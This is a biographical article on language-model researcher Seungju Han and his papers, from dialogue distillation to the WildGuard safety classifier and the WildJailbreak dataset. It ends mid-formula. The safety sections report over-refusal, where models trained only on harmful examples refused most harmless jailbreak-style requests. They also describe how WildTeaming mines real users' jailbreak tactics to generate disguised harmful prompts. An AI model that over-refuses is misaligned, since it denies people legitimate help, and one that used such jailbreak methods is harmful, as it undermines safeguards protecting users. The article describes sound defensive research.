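# Seungju Han: from Seoul National University to AI2 and Stanford

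## Education in Seoul and chatbot research at Hyperconnect, 2014–2022

Seungju Han is a language model researcher and a PhD student in computer science at Stanford University. Han was admitted in autumn 2025, according to the *School of Engineering* directory on Stanford Profiles. Han entered the field through a chatbot project at a company in Seoul, and later worked at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, and at NVIDIA.

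Han attended Seoul Science High School, which specialises in mathematics and science, from March 2014 to February 2017, and began a degree in electrical and computer engineering at Seoul National University in March 2017. According to Han's CV of March 2024, the degree was due to end in August 2024, and the seven and a half years include three years of mandatory military service. From January to March 2019, Han was an undergraduate intern under Bohyung Han in the university's Computer Vision Lab, working on knowledge distillation, a technique Han used again in chatbot research two years later. Searches for Han's papers also return those of a namesake at Samsung Electronics, whom dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists separately.

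In April 2019 Han became a machine learning engineer at Hyperconnect, a Seoul company that Match Group, the owner of Tinder, bought for $1.7 billion. Han stayed until August 2022, just before moving to AI2. Han's CV lists six first-author research projects from these years. Han shared first authorship with two or three colleagues on five of the papers, a common practice in machine learning, and was sole first author only on the latest. Buru Chang, Han's main collaborator, was last and corresponding author on all but the earliest.

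In a short biography on Underline, a site for conference talks, Han writes that one paper dealt with problems in the company's products and the other five were for developing a social chatbot meant to relieve loneliness.

The product paper, *Disentangling Label Distribution for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (Hong, Han and colleagues, 2020), deals with image classifiers whose training data contain many pictures of a few classes and only a handful of each of the rest. Its method, LADE, keeps those class frequencies out of the model's scores, so that an engineer can put in the frequencies expected in actual use. Han was one of three equal first authors, whose order was settled by a coin flip. The earliest of the chatbot papers, *Attentron* (Choi, Han and colleagues, 2020), presents a text-to-speech system that needs only a few recordings of a speaker. Han was again one of three equal first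 authors.

The remaining four papers are about text and use some technical terms. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then answer questions or hold a conversation. Fine-tuning adapts an existing model to a purpose by training it further on a smaller set of chosen data. Distillation trains one model on the outputs or scores of another, usually larger, model. Benchmarks are fixed sets of test items used to compare models.

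### G2R: a fast chatbot that learns from a slow one

Open-domain dialogue is conversation on any subject, rather than for a set task such as booking a ticket. In 2021, a company building an open-domain chatbot had two main options. A generative model writes each reply from scratch, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, running the network again for every token. A retrieval model picks a reply from a stored list. It turns the conversation so far into a vector and returns the reply whose vector has the highest dot product with it. This is very fast, but the model can't give a suitable reply if the list doesn't contain one.

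Kim, Seo and colleagues (2021) measured the problem in *Distilling the Knowledge of Large-scale Generative Models into Retrieval Models*. Blender 9.4B, then the largest open-domain conversation model available, has 9.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and took 1.4 seconds per reply on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor. A retrieval model with 256 million parameters took about 26 milliseconds, but human judges liked its replies considerably less. The paper's method, G2R ("generative-to-retrieval"), transfers some of the large model's ability to the small one in two steps. Han was one of four equal first authors.

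In the first step, Blender 9.4B wrote ten replies for each of some 274,000 conversation contexts in a collection of English dialogues, five with a minimum length of 10 tokens and five with a minimum of 20. The team used random sampling because the usual search for the most probable reply tends to return near-copies. They added the new replies to the training data and the stored list, which grew from 279,090 entries to 3,070,074. They used the search library FAISS to keep the longer list from slowing the system down.

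The small model apparently gained more from seeing many good replies in training than from having a longer list of replies to choose from. When Kim and colleagues enlarged only the list, the judges' score rose from 2.596 to 2.620 on a scale of 0 to 4. Enlarging only the training data raised it to 2.739, and enlarging both raised it to 2.770.

The second step transfers quality scores. The first step treats every added reply as equally correct, and some are better than others. So the large model also scores each reply by the probability it assigns to it:

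$$G(c, r) = \frac{\log P(r \mid c)}{|r|}$$

Here $c$ is the context, $r$ the reply and $|r|$ its length in tokens. Without the division, short replies would score higher because fewer probabilities are multiplied together. In one of the paper's examples, a speaker used to be a butcher but stopped. A generated reply asking why scored −1.38, and another that also added a remark about fresh meat scored −1.62. The reply in the original dataset, which asks whether the speaker has seen a particular science-fiction film, scored −2.55. A softmax function turns such scores into shares that add up to one. If these three replies were the only candidates, their shares would be 47.7%, 37.5% and 14.8%, and training would push the retrieval model's own scores towards the same proportions. The full method also includes the other generated replies, and counts randomly drawn wrong replies as zero. This distillation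 term makes up a tenth of the final training objective, and the ordinary task of picking a right reply out of wrong ones makes up the rest.

For the main test, at least three judges rated each system's replies to 200 contexts for appropriateness and informativeness, each on a scale from 0 to 2.

| System | Type | Combined score | Time per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with FAISS | retrieval | 2.596 | 25.7 ms |
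| After the first G2R step | retrieval | 2.759 | 25.3 ms |
| After both G2R steps | retrieval | 2.856 | 25.1 ms |
| Blender 90M | generative | 2.843 | 499.7 ms |
| Blender 2.7B | generative | 2.983 | 1,120.8 ms |
| Blender 9.4B | generative | 2.930 | 1,438.6 ms |
| Replies in the dataset | human | 2.788 | – |

The full system scored about the same as the smallest Blender model with a twentieth of the delay. Without a graphics card, it took 164 milliseconds to respond, compared with 1.9 seconds for the Blender model.

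The evidence for the speed gains is clearer than the evidence for quality. The quality gain over the original retrieval model is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but it comes mainly from appropriateness, and the difference in informativeness alone falls short of the usual threshold for significance. The second step's gain over the first could be due to chance (p = 0.199), as could the full system's lead over the human replies (p = 0.346). Those replies come from the same datasets as the question about the film and may not be a very high standard. The test found no significant difference from Blender 90M, but 200 examples are too few to show that the two are equally good.

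Much the same team also tried the opposite combination, in which a retrieval model finds a stored reply and a generative model uses it as an example when writing its own. In *Understanding and Improving the Exemplar-based Generation for Open-domain Conversation*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2021) found that earlier systems of this kind either made no use of the example or copied it. They trained their model on examples close to the correct reply in meaning but different in wording. Judges found its replies more appropriate than Blender 90M's in 57.7% of comparisons, excluding ties. Han was one of four equal first authors.

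### Pseudo Dialog Prompting: a character from eight lines

A chatbot normally needs training data for a particular personality to imitate it, but thousands of conversations with a character such as Spock aren't available. In *Meet Your Favorite Character*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied how well a chatbot could imitate a character using only a few of the character's lines and no further training. Han shared first authorship with Beomsu Kim and Jin Yong Yoo.

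The obvious approach is to put the lines into the model's prompt as a list of quotations. In the team's first trials this gave dull replies with little of the character in them. Their guess was that such lists seldom occur in the text from which a language model learns, whereas dialogues occur all the time, and speakers in a dialogue tend to keep their style. Pseudo Dialog Prompting therefore makes up the missing half of the conversation:

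1. For each of the character's lines, a retrieval model searches a set of ordinary chat messages for one that the line could plausibly answer.
2. The program arranges these pairs as a dialogue, with the lines most relevant to the user's message last.
3. The user's actual message follows, and the language model writes the character's next turn.

The search has two versions. The static version looks only for a message that fits the character's line. The dynamic version also favours messages that resemble what the user has just written, so that the prompt shows the character answering something similar. As a control, the team paired the lines with randomly chosen messages.

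They tested this on characters from television series, using eight hand-picked lines for each character and a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. In one example, the user announces a pick-up at noon. In the reply, Michael from the American version of *The Office* promises three times to be there, tells the user not to be late and then apologises.

Judges rated replies for five of the characters from 0 to 2 for strength of style. The plain list of quotations scored 1.200, the static version 1.277 and the dynamic version 1.331. The gap was wider with a separate classifier trained to recognise who is speaking, which gave the intended character an average probability of 0.21 with the list and 0.48 with the dynamic version. Even a model fine-tuned on the full dataset of characters' dialogues scored lower on style than the dynamic version, with 1.260 from the judges and 0.29 from the classifier.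 The pattern also held for three publicly available models.

But the replies were less coherent. Appropriateness fell from 1.263 with the list to 1.229 with the static version and 1.203 with the dynamic one, while the fine-tuned model scored highest, at 1.329. Han and colleagues suspected that some of the made-up pairs don't quite fit together and that this makes the model's replies less coherent too.

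The control, which used random messages, had a style score of 1.297, higher than the static version's, and a classifier probability of 0.48, nearly the same as the dynamic version's. The improvement in style seems to come mostly from the dialogue layout and rather little from the matching. The team called the result unexpected and left it for a later study. They also pointed out that someone could use the method to impersonate a real person from a few of their remarks.

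### Sem-Ent: measuring whether replies differ in meaning

Chatbots of this period often answered almost anything with "I don't know" or something equally safe. Researchers mostly tracked the problem by counting words. The common measure Dist-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a model's replies divided by the total number of such sequences. But the number of words two replies share is an unreliable guide to whether they mean the same thing. *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (Han, Kim and Chang, 2022) proposed a measure based on meaning, called Sem-Ent, short for semantic entropy. This is the paper with Han as sole first author.

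The calculation starts from the human replies in a training set. A language model turns each reply into a vector, and a standard clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into $k$ groups of similar meaning; the main experiments use 20. The chatbot under test then answers every context in a test set, and the program assigns each answer to the nearest group. If $p(j)$ is the share of answers that land in group $j$, then

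$$\text{Sem-Ent} = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} p(j)\,\log p(j)$$

The value is zero when all answers fall into one group and reaches its maximum, $\log k$, when they are spread evenly over all $k$ groups.

In an invented example with 100 answers in four groups, 70 answers fall into the first group and 10 into each of the others. The sum (with natural logarithms) is then 0.7 × 0.357 + 3 × 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.94. With 25 answers in each group, it would be log 4, or about 1.39. Because the measure pools answers to many different contexts, it also detects when a chatbot says much the same thing whatever the user writes. An earlier measure of semantic diversity could not detect this because it compared several answers to a single context.

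To test whether Sem-Ent matches human judgments of diversity, Han and colleagues combined two chatbots with four ways of choosing words, which gave eight settings. Annotators compared the settings in pairs, ten answers against ten, and their votes were used to compute a diversity score for each setting. Sem-Ent had a correlation of 0.810 with these scores, against 0.348 for Dist-3. It also correlated with how interesting people found the answers (0.789). These correlations are high, but they rest on only eight settings. The next-best measure, Ent-3, an entropy of three-word sequences, reached 0.702, and a lead of that size over so few settings could easily disappear with other chatbots.

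The same groups helped to explain the dullness. In DailyDialog, a widely used set of everyday English conversations, almost half of the human replies fall into five of the 20 groups, and the largest groups are full of thanks, goodbyes and "I know". The image data in the LADE paper is imbalanced in the same way, and the remedy here, a training method called DRESS, also corrects for frequency. It multiplies each reply's contribution to training by $(1 - p)^{30}$, where $p$ is the share of the data in that reply's group. A reply from a group with 15% of the data would get a weight of about 0.008, and one from a group with 2% about 0.55. When the model itself produces a reply from one of the most frequent groups during training, DRESS also treats that reply as an example to avoid.

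With DRESS, the Sem-Ent score of Blender 90M on DailyDialog rose from 2.55 to 2.78, out of a maximum of about 3.00. Some improvement was to be expected, since the method directly targets what Sem-Ent measures, so the gains on other measures are more telling. Word-based measures also rose (Dist-3 from 0.39 to 0.46), and judges found the new replies more appropriate than the ordinary model's in 35.3% of comparisons and less appropriate in 24.7%, with ties in the rest. The margins over some competing methods were much smaller, and the authors acknowledge that they could not afford enough annotations for every comparison to reach significance. They ran each experiment once, and only in English.

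Sem-Ent doesn't measure whether an answer suits the question, so a chatbot that replied with random sentences from a large enough book would probably score very well on it. When the team raised the exponent from 30 to 100, Sem-Ent rose again, to 2.84, while an automatic measure of coherence fell. The team advises using Sem-Ent only alongside such a measure.

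## Conversation in video and social norms in images at AI2, 2022–2023

In September 2022, while still an undergraduate, Han became a visiting student researcher at AI2, the institute that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. His adviser was Yejin Choi, a professor at the University of Washington who also oversaw AI2's Mosaic project, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' profile *Yejin Choi*. Choi's group studied common sense, the everyday knowledge about people and things that people rarely write down. In 2021 the group presented Delphi, a language model trained to predict how people would judge an action described in a sentence. Choi later became a senior director at NVIDIA and then a professor at Stanford, and Han also went to both.

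Han's CV names Nouha Dziri, Jack Hessel and Youngjae Yu as hosts at AI2. Han later worked with Dziri on language model safety. Hessel had led the work on Sherlock, a dataset of the inferences people draw from pictures. Yu was a postdoctoral researcher on the Mosaic team until 2023 and then an assistant professor at Yonsei University in Seoul, according to Seoul National University, where Yu has taught since 2025.

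Han worked with Hessel and Yu on vision-language models, which take images or video together with text. On a homepage from April 2024, Han describes this work as "scalable data collection". That description fits both main papers, in which a language model did much of the data preparation. Han was the sole first author of both, and the third of five authors on a smaller 2023 workshop paper about explaining why people laugh in videos.

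### CHAMPAGNE: dialogues from web videos

The Hyperconnect chatbots were trained on written conversations, in which everything the other person needs to know has to be in the words. In spoken conversation, people also rely on what they can see. If someone is teaching a friend to tie a knot, a transcript will be full of "like this" and "no, the other one", and a model can't determine from the transcript alone what either phrase refers to. In *CHAMPAGNE*, Han, Hessel and colleagues (2023) set out to train a conversation model that also takes account of gestures, actions and surroundings.

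Web videos contain a lot of such conversation, but their automatic transcripts are full of errors and don't read as dialogues. The team used a pretrained language model to turn the transcripts into cleaner dialogues while keeping their meaning. This produced YTD-18M, a collection of 18 million dialogues with their source videos. The language model rewrote what people had said, whereas the large model in G2R generated new replies.

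Human judges found the dialogues more sensible and specific than those in MMDialog, an earlier collection of about a million, and the new dialogues were still grounded in what the pictures show. Sensible, specific dialogue can still be inaccurate, because a language model could turn a garbled transcript into a plausible exchange that never took place.

The CHAMPAGNE model learned to hold a conversation by training on this collection. After fine-tuning, it achieved the best published results at the time on four vision-language tasks involving real-world conversation. The team released the data, models and code.

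### NormLens: when an ordinary action becomes wrong

Reading a book is normally fine, but not while driving. Philosophers and computer scientists call such a norm defeasible, meaning that it holds by default but further facts about the situation can strengthen, weaken or overturn it. Delphi and similar systems received those facts in words, although people usually see them. In *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could judge an action when only an image shows the circumstances. Their benchmark, NormLens, contains about 10,000 human judgments on some 2,200 image-action pairs.

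The actions had to be harmless in themselves, because a model could give the right answer about an action like stealing a purse without using the picture. People were bad at inventing varied situations of this kind, so the team used ChatGPT. They gave it 15,000 descriptions of images from existing datasets, including Sherlock, and asked it to propose actions that would be fine in the image described but wrong in some other scene. For two people sitting together on a sofa, it might propose reading a book, which would be wrong while driving a car.

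Two more rounds of prompting removed actions that would be impossible in the new scene and actions that ChatGPT rated as acceptable there on a second pass. The team then searched 1.4 million image descriptions to find a picture close to each remaining scene, which gave 18,000 combinations. Funerals and hospitals kept coming up, so the team limited how often these and a few other settings could appear.

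Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judged a random sample of the combinations. Five people labeled each one "wrong", "okay" or "impossible" and explained their choice. Another worker then reviewed each explanation, and the team dropped the judgments the reviewer rejected.

The remaining judgments were unanimous for 934 situations. For another 1,049, they were split between two of the three answers, and the team kept these as a separate part of the benchmark. The last 230 drew all three answers and are in the released data but don't count towards the scores. Keeping the split cases is better than forcing a majority verdict on them, but the review probably makes people look somewhat more united than they were. In the unanimous part, an average of 4.59 of the five judgments on each situation remained. The form asked reviewers whether they agreed with the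 statement, so some of the removed judgments may have been reasonable minority views.

ChatGPT had rated every one of these actions as wrong in its scene. In the 934 cases where people were unanimous, they agreed with ChatGPT in only 187, judging the action okay in 350 and impossible in 397. Han and colleagues conclude that a language model's moral judgments often differ from people's and that such a benchmark needs human annotators. The second point is convincing. But errors in ChatGPT's ratings can't explain all of the mismatch, because ChatGPT rated a written scene and people saw the closest picture the search found. If the picture lacks something the action requires, "impossible" is the right answer even if the original rating was sound.

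The team tested language models that received only the action, language models that also received a caption of the picture written by the vision-language model BLIP-2, and vision-language models that received the picture itself. For a selection of these systems, the table gives the percentage of unanimous situations in which the system gave the same answer as people. The average gives each of the three answers equal weight.

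| System | Input besides the action | Wrong | Okay | Impossible | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | none | 32.6 | 91.1 | 2.8 | 42.2 |
| GPT-4 | none | 30.5 | 97.4 | 1.8 | 43.2 |
| Vicuna-13B | caption | 18.7 | 99.1 | 8.3 | 42.1 |
| ChatGPT | caption | 71.1 | 67.7 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4 | caption | 61.5 | 73.7 | 88.9 | 74.7 |
| LLaVA | picture | 3.2 | 98.6 | 1.0 | 34.3 |
| InstructBLIP (Flan-12B) | picture | 24.6 | 98.6 | 2.5 | 41.9 |

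The vision-language models of 2023 answered "okay" to almost everything. The paper reports that they did worse than always answering "impossible", which it scores at 42.5%. But 42.5% is the share of cases that were "impossible", while the models' scores are averages over the three answers. Calculated the same way, always answering "impossible" would score 33.3%, just below the weakest model. The practical conclusion hardly changes, because always answering "okay" would also score 33.3%.

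GPT-4 gained more than 30 points when it was given a one-line caption of each picture, which shows that the benchmark depends on the pictures. The result also suggests that weak reasoning, as well as weak visual perception, limited the vision-language models. BLIP-2 scored only 39.8% when it judged the pictures itself, but its captions raised GPT-4's score to 74.7%.

It's less clear how much ChatGPT would gain from better captions. When the team gave it the original image descriptions instead of BLIP-2's captions, its score on "wrong" situations rose from 71.1% to 80.2%. The paper cites this as evidence that visual understanding is crucial. But the scores on the other two answers fell, and the average works out to 60.7%, about three points lower than before. Perhaps the better descriptions mainly brought ChatGPT's answers closer to its earlier judgment that all these actions were wrong.

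The test has no separate human score. For the unanimous part, the team selected only cases on which all the annotators agreed, and GPT-4 missed about a quarter of them. In the split part, either of the two answers people gave counts as correct, so guessing would score 66.6%. GPT-4 with captions scored 85.9%. In both parts, GPT-4's score was roughly three fifths of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

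Models also had to explain their judgments, and their explanations were scored by how many words and phrases they shared with human ones. GPT-4 with captions again came first. Word overlap is a poor measure of similarity in meaning, as Han had argued in the Sem-Ent paper a year earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of whether the reasons were good.

Finally, the team tried to improve the weaker models without paying for more human judgments. They gave ChatGPT 30,000 image descriptions, and for each one it wrote a wrong action, an acceptable action and an action unrelated to the scene, all with explanations. Combined with the images, these made 90,000 examples for fine-tuning. The method is again distillation, here used to transfer social knowledge from a text-only model to models that work with images.

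All five fine-tuned systems moved closer to people's judgments. LLaVA rose from 34.3% to 49.7% on the unanimous part, and GPT-3 Davinci with captions made the largest gain, from 36.6% to 58.0%. Most of the systems became more cautious and began to reject some actions that people found okay. Vicuna's score on "okay" situations fell from 99.1% to 64.0%, but a fall was hard to avoid because it had approved of nearly everything before. None of the five reached the 63.9% of ChatGPT with captions, and they still recognised fewer than half of the "wrong" situations. ChatGPT had produced the training labels, which people did not check, and its judgments had often differed from people's on the benchmark.

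### What agreement with people measures

NormLens measures whether a model's answers match those of the dataset's annotators. That is useful to know about a model that has to get along with people, but a model can match the annotators and be morally mistaken. If they shared a prejudice, a model without it would lose points. The annotators were English speakers living in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and Han and colleagues warn that the dataset may not cover the norms of other cultures and that averaging can hide valid minority views. Where the annotators were split, a model gets full credit even for siding with one against four, so the score there doesn't really measure agreement with average opinion.

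The benchmark also covers a good deal besides morality. Its notion of norms deliberately includes social convention, and danger often counts as well. One of the worked examples in ChatGPT's filtering instructions classes petting a cat as morally inappropriate if there is a snake in the room. The largest group of unanimous cases concerns what is physically possible. GPT-4 scored highest on these cases (88.9%) and lowest on actions that people considered wrong (61.5%), so its average of 74.7% overstates how well it recognised wrongdoing.

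The model scores are from 2023, and all these systems are long out of date. Later benchmarks use different questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but they show that later models still had the problem. The closest successor is *MM-SCALE*, in which Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) pair each image with several actions and ask which is more acceptable. In one example, someone accepts an opened bottle of water from a stranger. That sounds risky without the image, which shows a person suffering from the heat, in public and in daylight, and a worried older passer-by.

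Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, ordered such pairs the same way people did in 53% to 62% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Park and colleagues also give a human baseline, which NormLens lacks: a single annotator agreed with the other two in 72% of cases. When people had relied on the picture, the models' written reasoning usually relied on the text alone, according to an automatic checker that human reviewers agreed with only 71.5% of the time. Park and colleagues state that a model that disagrees with their annotators isn't necessarily morally wrong.

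*NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) addressed the cultural limits. People from 16 countries checked pairs of images that differ in one meaningful detail. In Japan, for instance, giving someone a plate with four fish on it is offensive because the word for four sounds like the word for death, while a plate with three is unremarkable. A model has to classify both images correctly, and guessing would succeed about 11% of the time. The best of 21 models, Gemini 3.0 Flash, scored 25.3%. As in NormLens, text worked better than images. GPT-5.2's score rose from 22.7% to 45.3% when it received descriptions in place of the images. It still failed on more than half of the pairs, so errors in visual perception explain only part of the difficulty.

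Such results depend heavily on how hard the questions are. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 92.5% for GPT-4o on pictures illustrating five norms, but the same model scored 16.3% on NormViz. Stronger models released since these tests may score higher.

*EgoNormia* (2025) tested models with multiple-choice questions about first-person videos and found that they did much worse than people. *NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had people review *EgoNormia*'s answers, and they often disagreed with the ones marked correct, mostly because those answers neglected safety or coordination with others. *NoRA* instead has models propose an action and connect it to visible facts and reasons, and it accepts that several actions may be reasonable. It still compares the result with human annotations, and describes its target as "deliberately narrower than universal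 moral truth".

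## Research on language model safety, 2024–2026

In 2024 Han moved from vision-language models to language model safety, working in a group around AI2 researcher Nouha Dziri. The group included Allyson Ettinger of AI2, Kavel Rao of the University of Washington, and Liwei Jiang, who was at both institutions and had co-authored NormLens. Dziri (2024) announced the group's first two products that June in *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit*. WildGuard labels prompts and responses. WildTeaming collects ways real users have bypassed chatbots' safety training and uses them to generate new test prompts.

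Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but this training can fail when a user writes a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get a response that the training should prevent. It can also cause over-refusal, in which the model refuses a harmless request. Developers use moderation classifiers, models that label prompts or responses (for example, as harmful or harmless), to measure these failures or to block harmful text before a user sees it. In early 2024, they could pay to use GPT-4 for this or choose one of several free classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard 2.

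Rao, Han and colleagues found in *WildGuard* (2024) that the free classifiers had trouble judging disguised prompts and detecting refusals. Llama Guard 2 scored 85.6 out of 100 on direct prompts but only 46.1 on jailbreak-style prompts, while GPT-4 scored 93.4 and 81.6. On a separate test of refusal detection, a classifier built for the task scored 74.3, a simple search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" scored 71.0, and GPT-4 scored 98.1. Han and Rao shared first authorship of the paper, which appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

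These are F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ (the share of flagged items that really are harmful) with recall $R$ (the share of harmful items that the classifier flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a test has 100 harmful prompts and a classifier flags 60 prompts, 54 of them correctly, the classifier's precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.54, and its F1 score is about 0.68, or 68 on the paper's scale.

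### WildGuard: three labels for one exchange

WildGuard detects whether a prompt is harmful, whether the response to it is harmful, and whether that response is a refusal. In the paper's example, a user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A model might explain how to do it, or it might mistake "kill" for a reference to violence and refuse to help.

| Response | Harmful prompt | Harmful response | Refusal |
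|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to stop the program | no | no | no |
| Declines to help with violence | no | no | yes |

Only the third label differs, so a classifier that detects only harm can't count over-refusals. Rao and colleagues tried to use Llama Guard 2 for this by treating every harmless response as a refusal. This worked fairly well on harmful prompts, where a harmless response is usually a refusal, scoring 82.2. The score fell to 53.8 when harmless prompts were included.

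The team built a dataset called WildGuardMix to train and test the classifier. The training set has 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with a response. About 87% of the items are synthetic, meaning that a model wrote them. GPT-4 wrote harmful requests in 13 risk categories, along with harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about the safest way to strike a match. The team then used WildTeaming to produce disguised versions of both. Another 11% come from older safety datasets written by people, and 2% from logs of real conversations with chatbots.

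For many of the synthetic prompts, several language models wrote one response that complied and one that refused. An early version of the classifier often mislabelled complicated responses, especially ones that begin with a warning but then help, so GPT-4 wrote more of them. GPT-4 also checked whether the other responses were as intended. In a sample of 500 items, its labels agreed with the majority of human annotators on 92% of items for harmful prompts, 82% for harmful responses and 95% for refusals. WildGuard was trained partly on GPT-4's labels, another case of distillation.

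Three human annotators judged each of the roughly 1,750 prompt-response pairs in the test set, and the majority decided each label. (The paper's figure of 5,299 test items counts the three kinds of label separately.) On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the annotators agreed more about refusals (0.72) than about harmful prompts (0.55) or harmful responses (0.50). The team then rechecked the labels that GPT-4 disagreed with, which may have tilted the test slightly in GPT-4's favour.

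WildGuard is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B-v0.3, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Training took around five hours on four graphics processors. The choice of base model mattered little, and the training data seem to account for most of the improvement over Meta's classifiers, Llama Guard and Llama Guard 2. When the team trained the two Meta models that underlie those classifiers on its own data, both averaged 86.0 at detecting harmful prompts on five public benchmarks, compared with 74.4 and 77.0 for Meta's classifiers.

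The table gives F1 scores on the new test set for WildGuard, GPT-4 and some of the open classifiers. MD-Judge and HarmBench-Llama label only responses. The team derived refusal scores for these two classifiers and Llama Guard 2 from the classifiers' harm labels.

| Classifier | Harmful prompts (disguised only) | Harmful prompts (all) | Harmful responses | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 46.1 | 70.9 | 66.5 | 53.8 |
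| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 74.5 | 78.5 | 49.1 | 41.8 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 76.8 | 55.5 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | 45.7 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4 | 81.6 | 87.9 | 77.3 | 92.4 |
| WildGuard | 85.5 | 88.9 | 75.4 | 88.6 |

WildGuard's largest lead over the other open classifiers is in detecting refusals. The paper concludes that WildGuard matches GPT-4, which is accurate for harmful prompts and responses but slightly overstated for refusals. On public benchmarks, WildGuard scored 86.1 for prompts and 82.4 for responses, against GPT-4's 84.6 and 82.0, but on the public refusal test it scored 92.8 against 98.1. The public benchmarks are probably the better guide, because the team's own test set came from the same process as most of the training data. WildGuard led the best open classifier for harmful prompts by about 10 points on the team's test and 6 on the public ones.

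The team also retrained the classifier, leaving out one data source each time. Without the disguised synthetic prompts, its score on disguised prompts fell from 85.5 to 77.1. Leaving out the real conversations removed only 1,888 prompts, but the score on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real users' prompts, fell from 70.8 to 60.5. This suggests that even a large amount of synthetic data can't fully replace a small amount of real data.

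Rao and colleagues tested WildGuard as a filter on the prompts and responses of Tulu 2, an open chatbot with 7 billion parameters. Whenever WildGuard detected harm in either, the system replaced the chatbot's answer with a refusal. The chatbot complied with 79.8% of 2,000 disguised harmful prompts without the filter and 2.4% with it. Refusals of 250 harmless prompts in the same style rose from none to one (0.4%). With Llama Guard 2 as the filter, the system complied with 53.1% of the harmful prompts. With Aegis-Guard-Defensive, it complied with 12.4% but also refused 16.0% of the harmless prompts.

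That is a very good result, but WildTeaming generated the test prompts as well as many of WildGuard's training prompts. A filter trained on one program's disguises may do worse against those that people invent. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic prompts may not resemble real ones closely enough, and that other developers may define harm and refusal differently. WildGuard also doesn't identify the kind of harm it has found, and its mistakes would let some harmful material through an automated system. All these scores are the team's own, from June 2024, so they don't show how WildGuard compares with more recent classifiers.

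### WildJailbreak: harmless requests that look harmful

Besides filtering, the group's other approach was to train the chatbot itself to handle such prompts. Jiang was the first author of *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), and Rao and Han were joint second authors. In addition to WildTeaming, the paper presents WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 prompts with suitable responses for safety training. Other developers had little data of this kind because leading companies kept theirs private even when they released their models.

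WildJailbreak contains 50,050 direct harmful requests and 50,050 direct harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to eliminate bacteria when preparing sushi. It also has 82,728 disguised harmful requests and 78,706 harmless ones disguised in the same way. The harmful requests are paired with refusals and the harmless ones with helpful answers.

WildJailbreak includes harmless requests that take the same form as the harmful ones and differ only in intent. They are meant to stop a model from doing well in training by refusing anything with an alarming word or an elaborate set-up. To test this, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 300,000 general examples with various parts of WildJailbreak added.

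| Safety data added | Complied with disguised harmful requests | Refused disguised harmless requests | Refused direct harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| Harmful requests only | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| All four types | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% |

With only harmful examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless requests written like jailbreaks. Adding the look-alikes almost eliminated this problem, and the model still resisted nearly all the harmful requests. The benefit was small for direct requests, because over-refusal there had hardly increased.

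The disguised requests in this test again came from WildTeaming. On a collection of jailbreaks from other researchers, the success rate fell from 66.0% to 14.0% with the full dataset, a large but less complete improvement. The safety training did little harm to the model's general ability. Its score rose on one test of conversation and fell slightly on another. Just 2,000 safety examples helped considerably, but the model needed tens of thousands to do well on all four types of request.

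### The dispute over open release

AI2 gave its reasons for publishing such work in *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024). Outsiders who see only a closed model's output can't find out what the model has learned or how it uses its training data. Fixes made without this knowledge tend to patch one narrow behaviour at a time and often don't last. AI2 also considers AI safety too large a problem for any single institution, so it wants to make data, models and evaluation methods available to everyone.

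One objection to publishing safety research is that attackers can use it too. Rao and colleagues concede that WildGuardMix could inadvertently help people create harmful content. In a later paper, *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) write that attackers can study a published defence to find ways around it, and that someone could reverse the paper's training objective to produce a deliberately harmful model.

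*WildTeaming at Scale* answers that what matters is marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could do without it. The paper judges that the benefits for safety research far outweigh this risk, but it doesn't measure the risk. The chat logs behind WildTeaming were already public, which favours release. But in the paper's own experiments, WildTeaming produced more varied successful attacks than earlier methods and needed fewer attempts, so it does give attackers something new.

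The group set limits on openness. It planned to require users of WildGuardMix to accept terms of use, and to give WildJailbreak only to researchers who accepted such terms and explained why they needed it. This is a sensible compromise, although terms of use can't stop someone who has the data from sharing it.

### RepBend, SAFEL and DUSK

Han was a middle author of three more safety papers, written mainly by researchers at universities in Seoul. Youngjae Yu, one of Han's hosts at AI2, co-authored all three.

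In the 2025 representation-bending paper, Yousefpour and colleagues argue that filters such as WildGuard have to check every query, need updates as attacks change, and don't make the model itself any safer. They also argue that training on known jailbreaks doesn't protect a model well against new kinds. Their method, RepBend, changes a model's representations, the patterns of numbers inside the network as it processes a text. Two of its three sources of training examples, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, come from the earlier work.

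RepBend fine-tunes a copy of the model and compares the copy's representations with the original's. Training minimises

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v_s\rVert - \alpha\lVert v_u\rVert - \beta\, C_u + \gamma\, D$$

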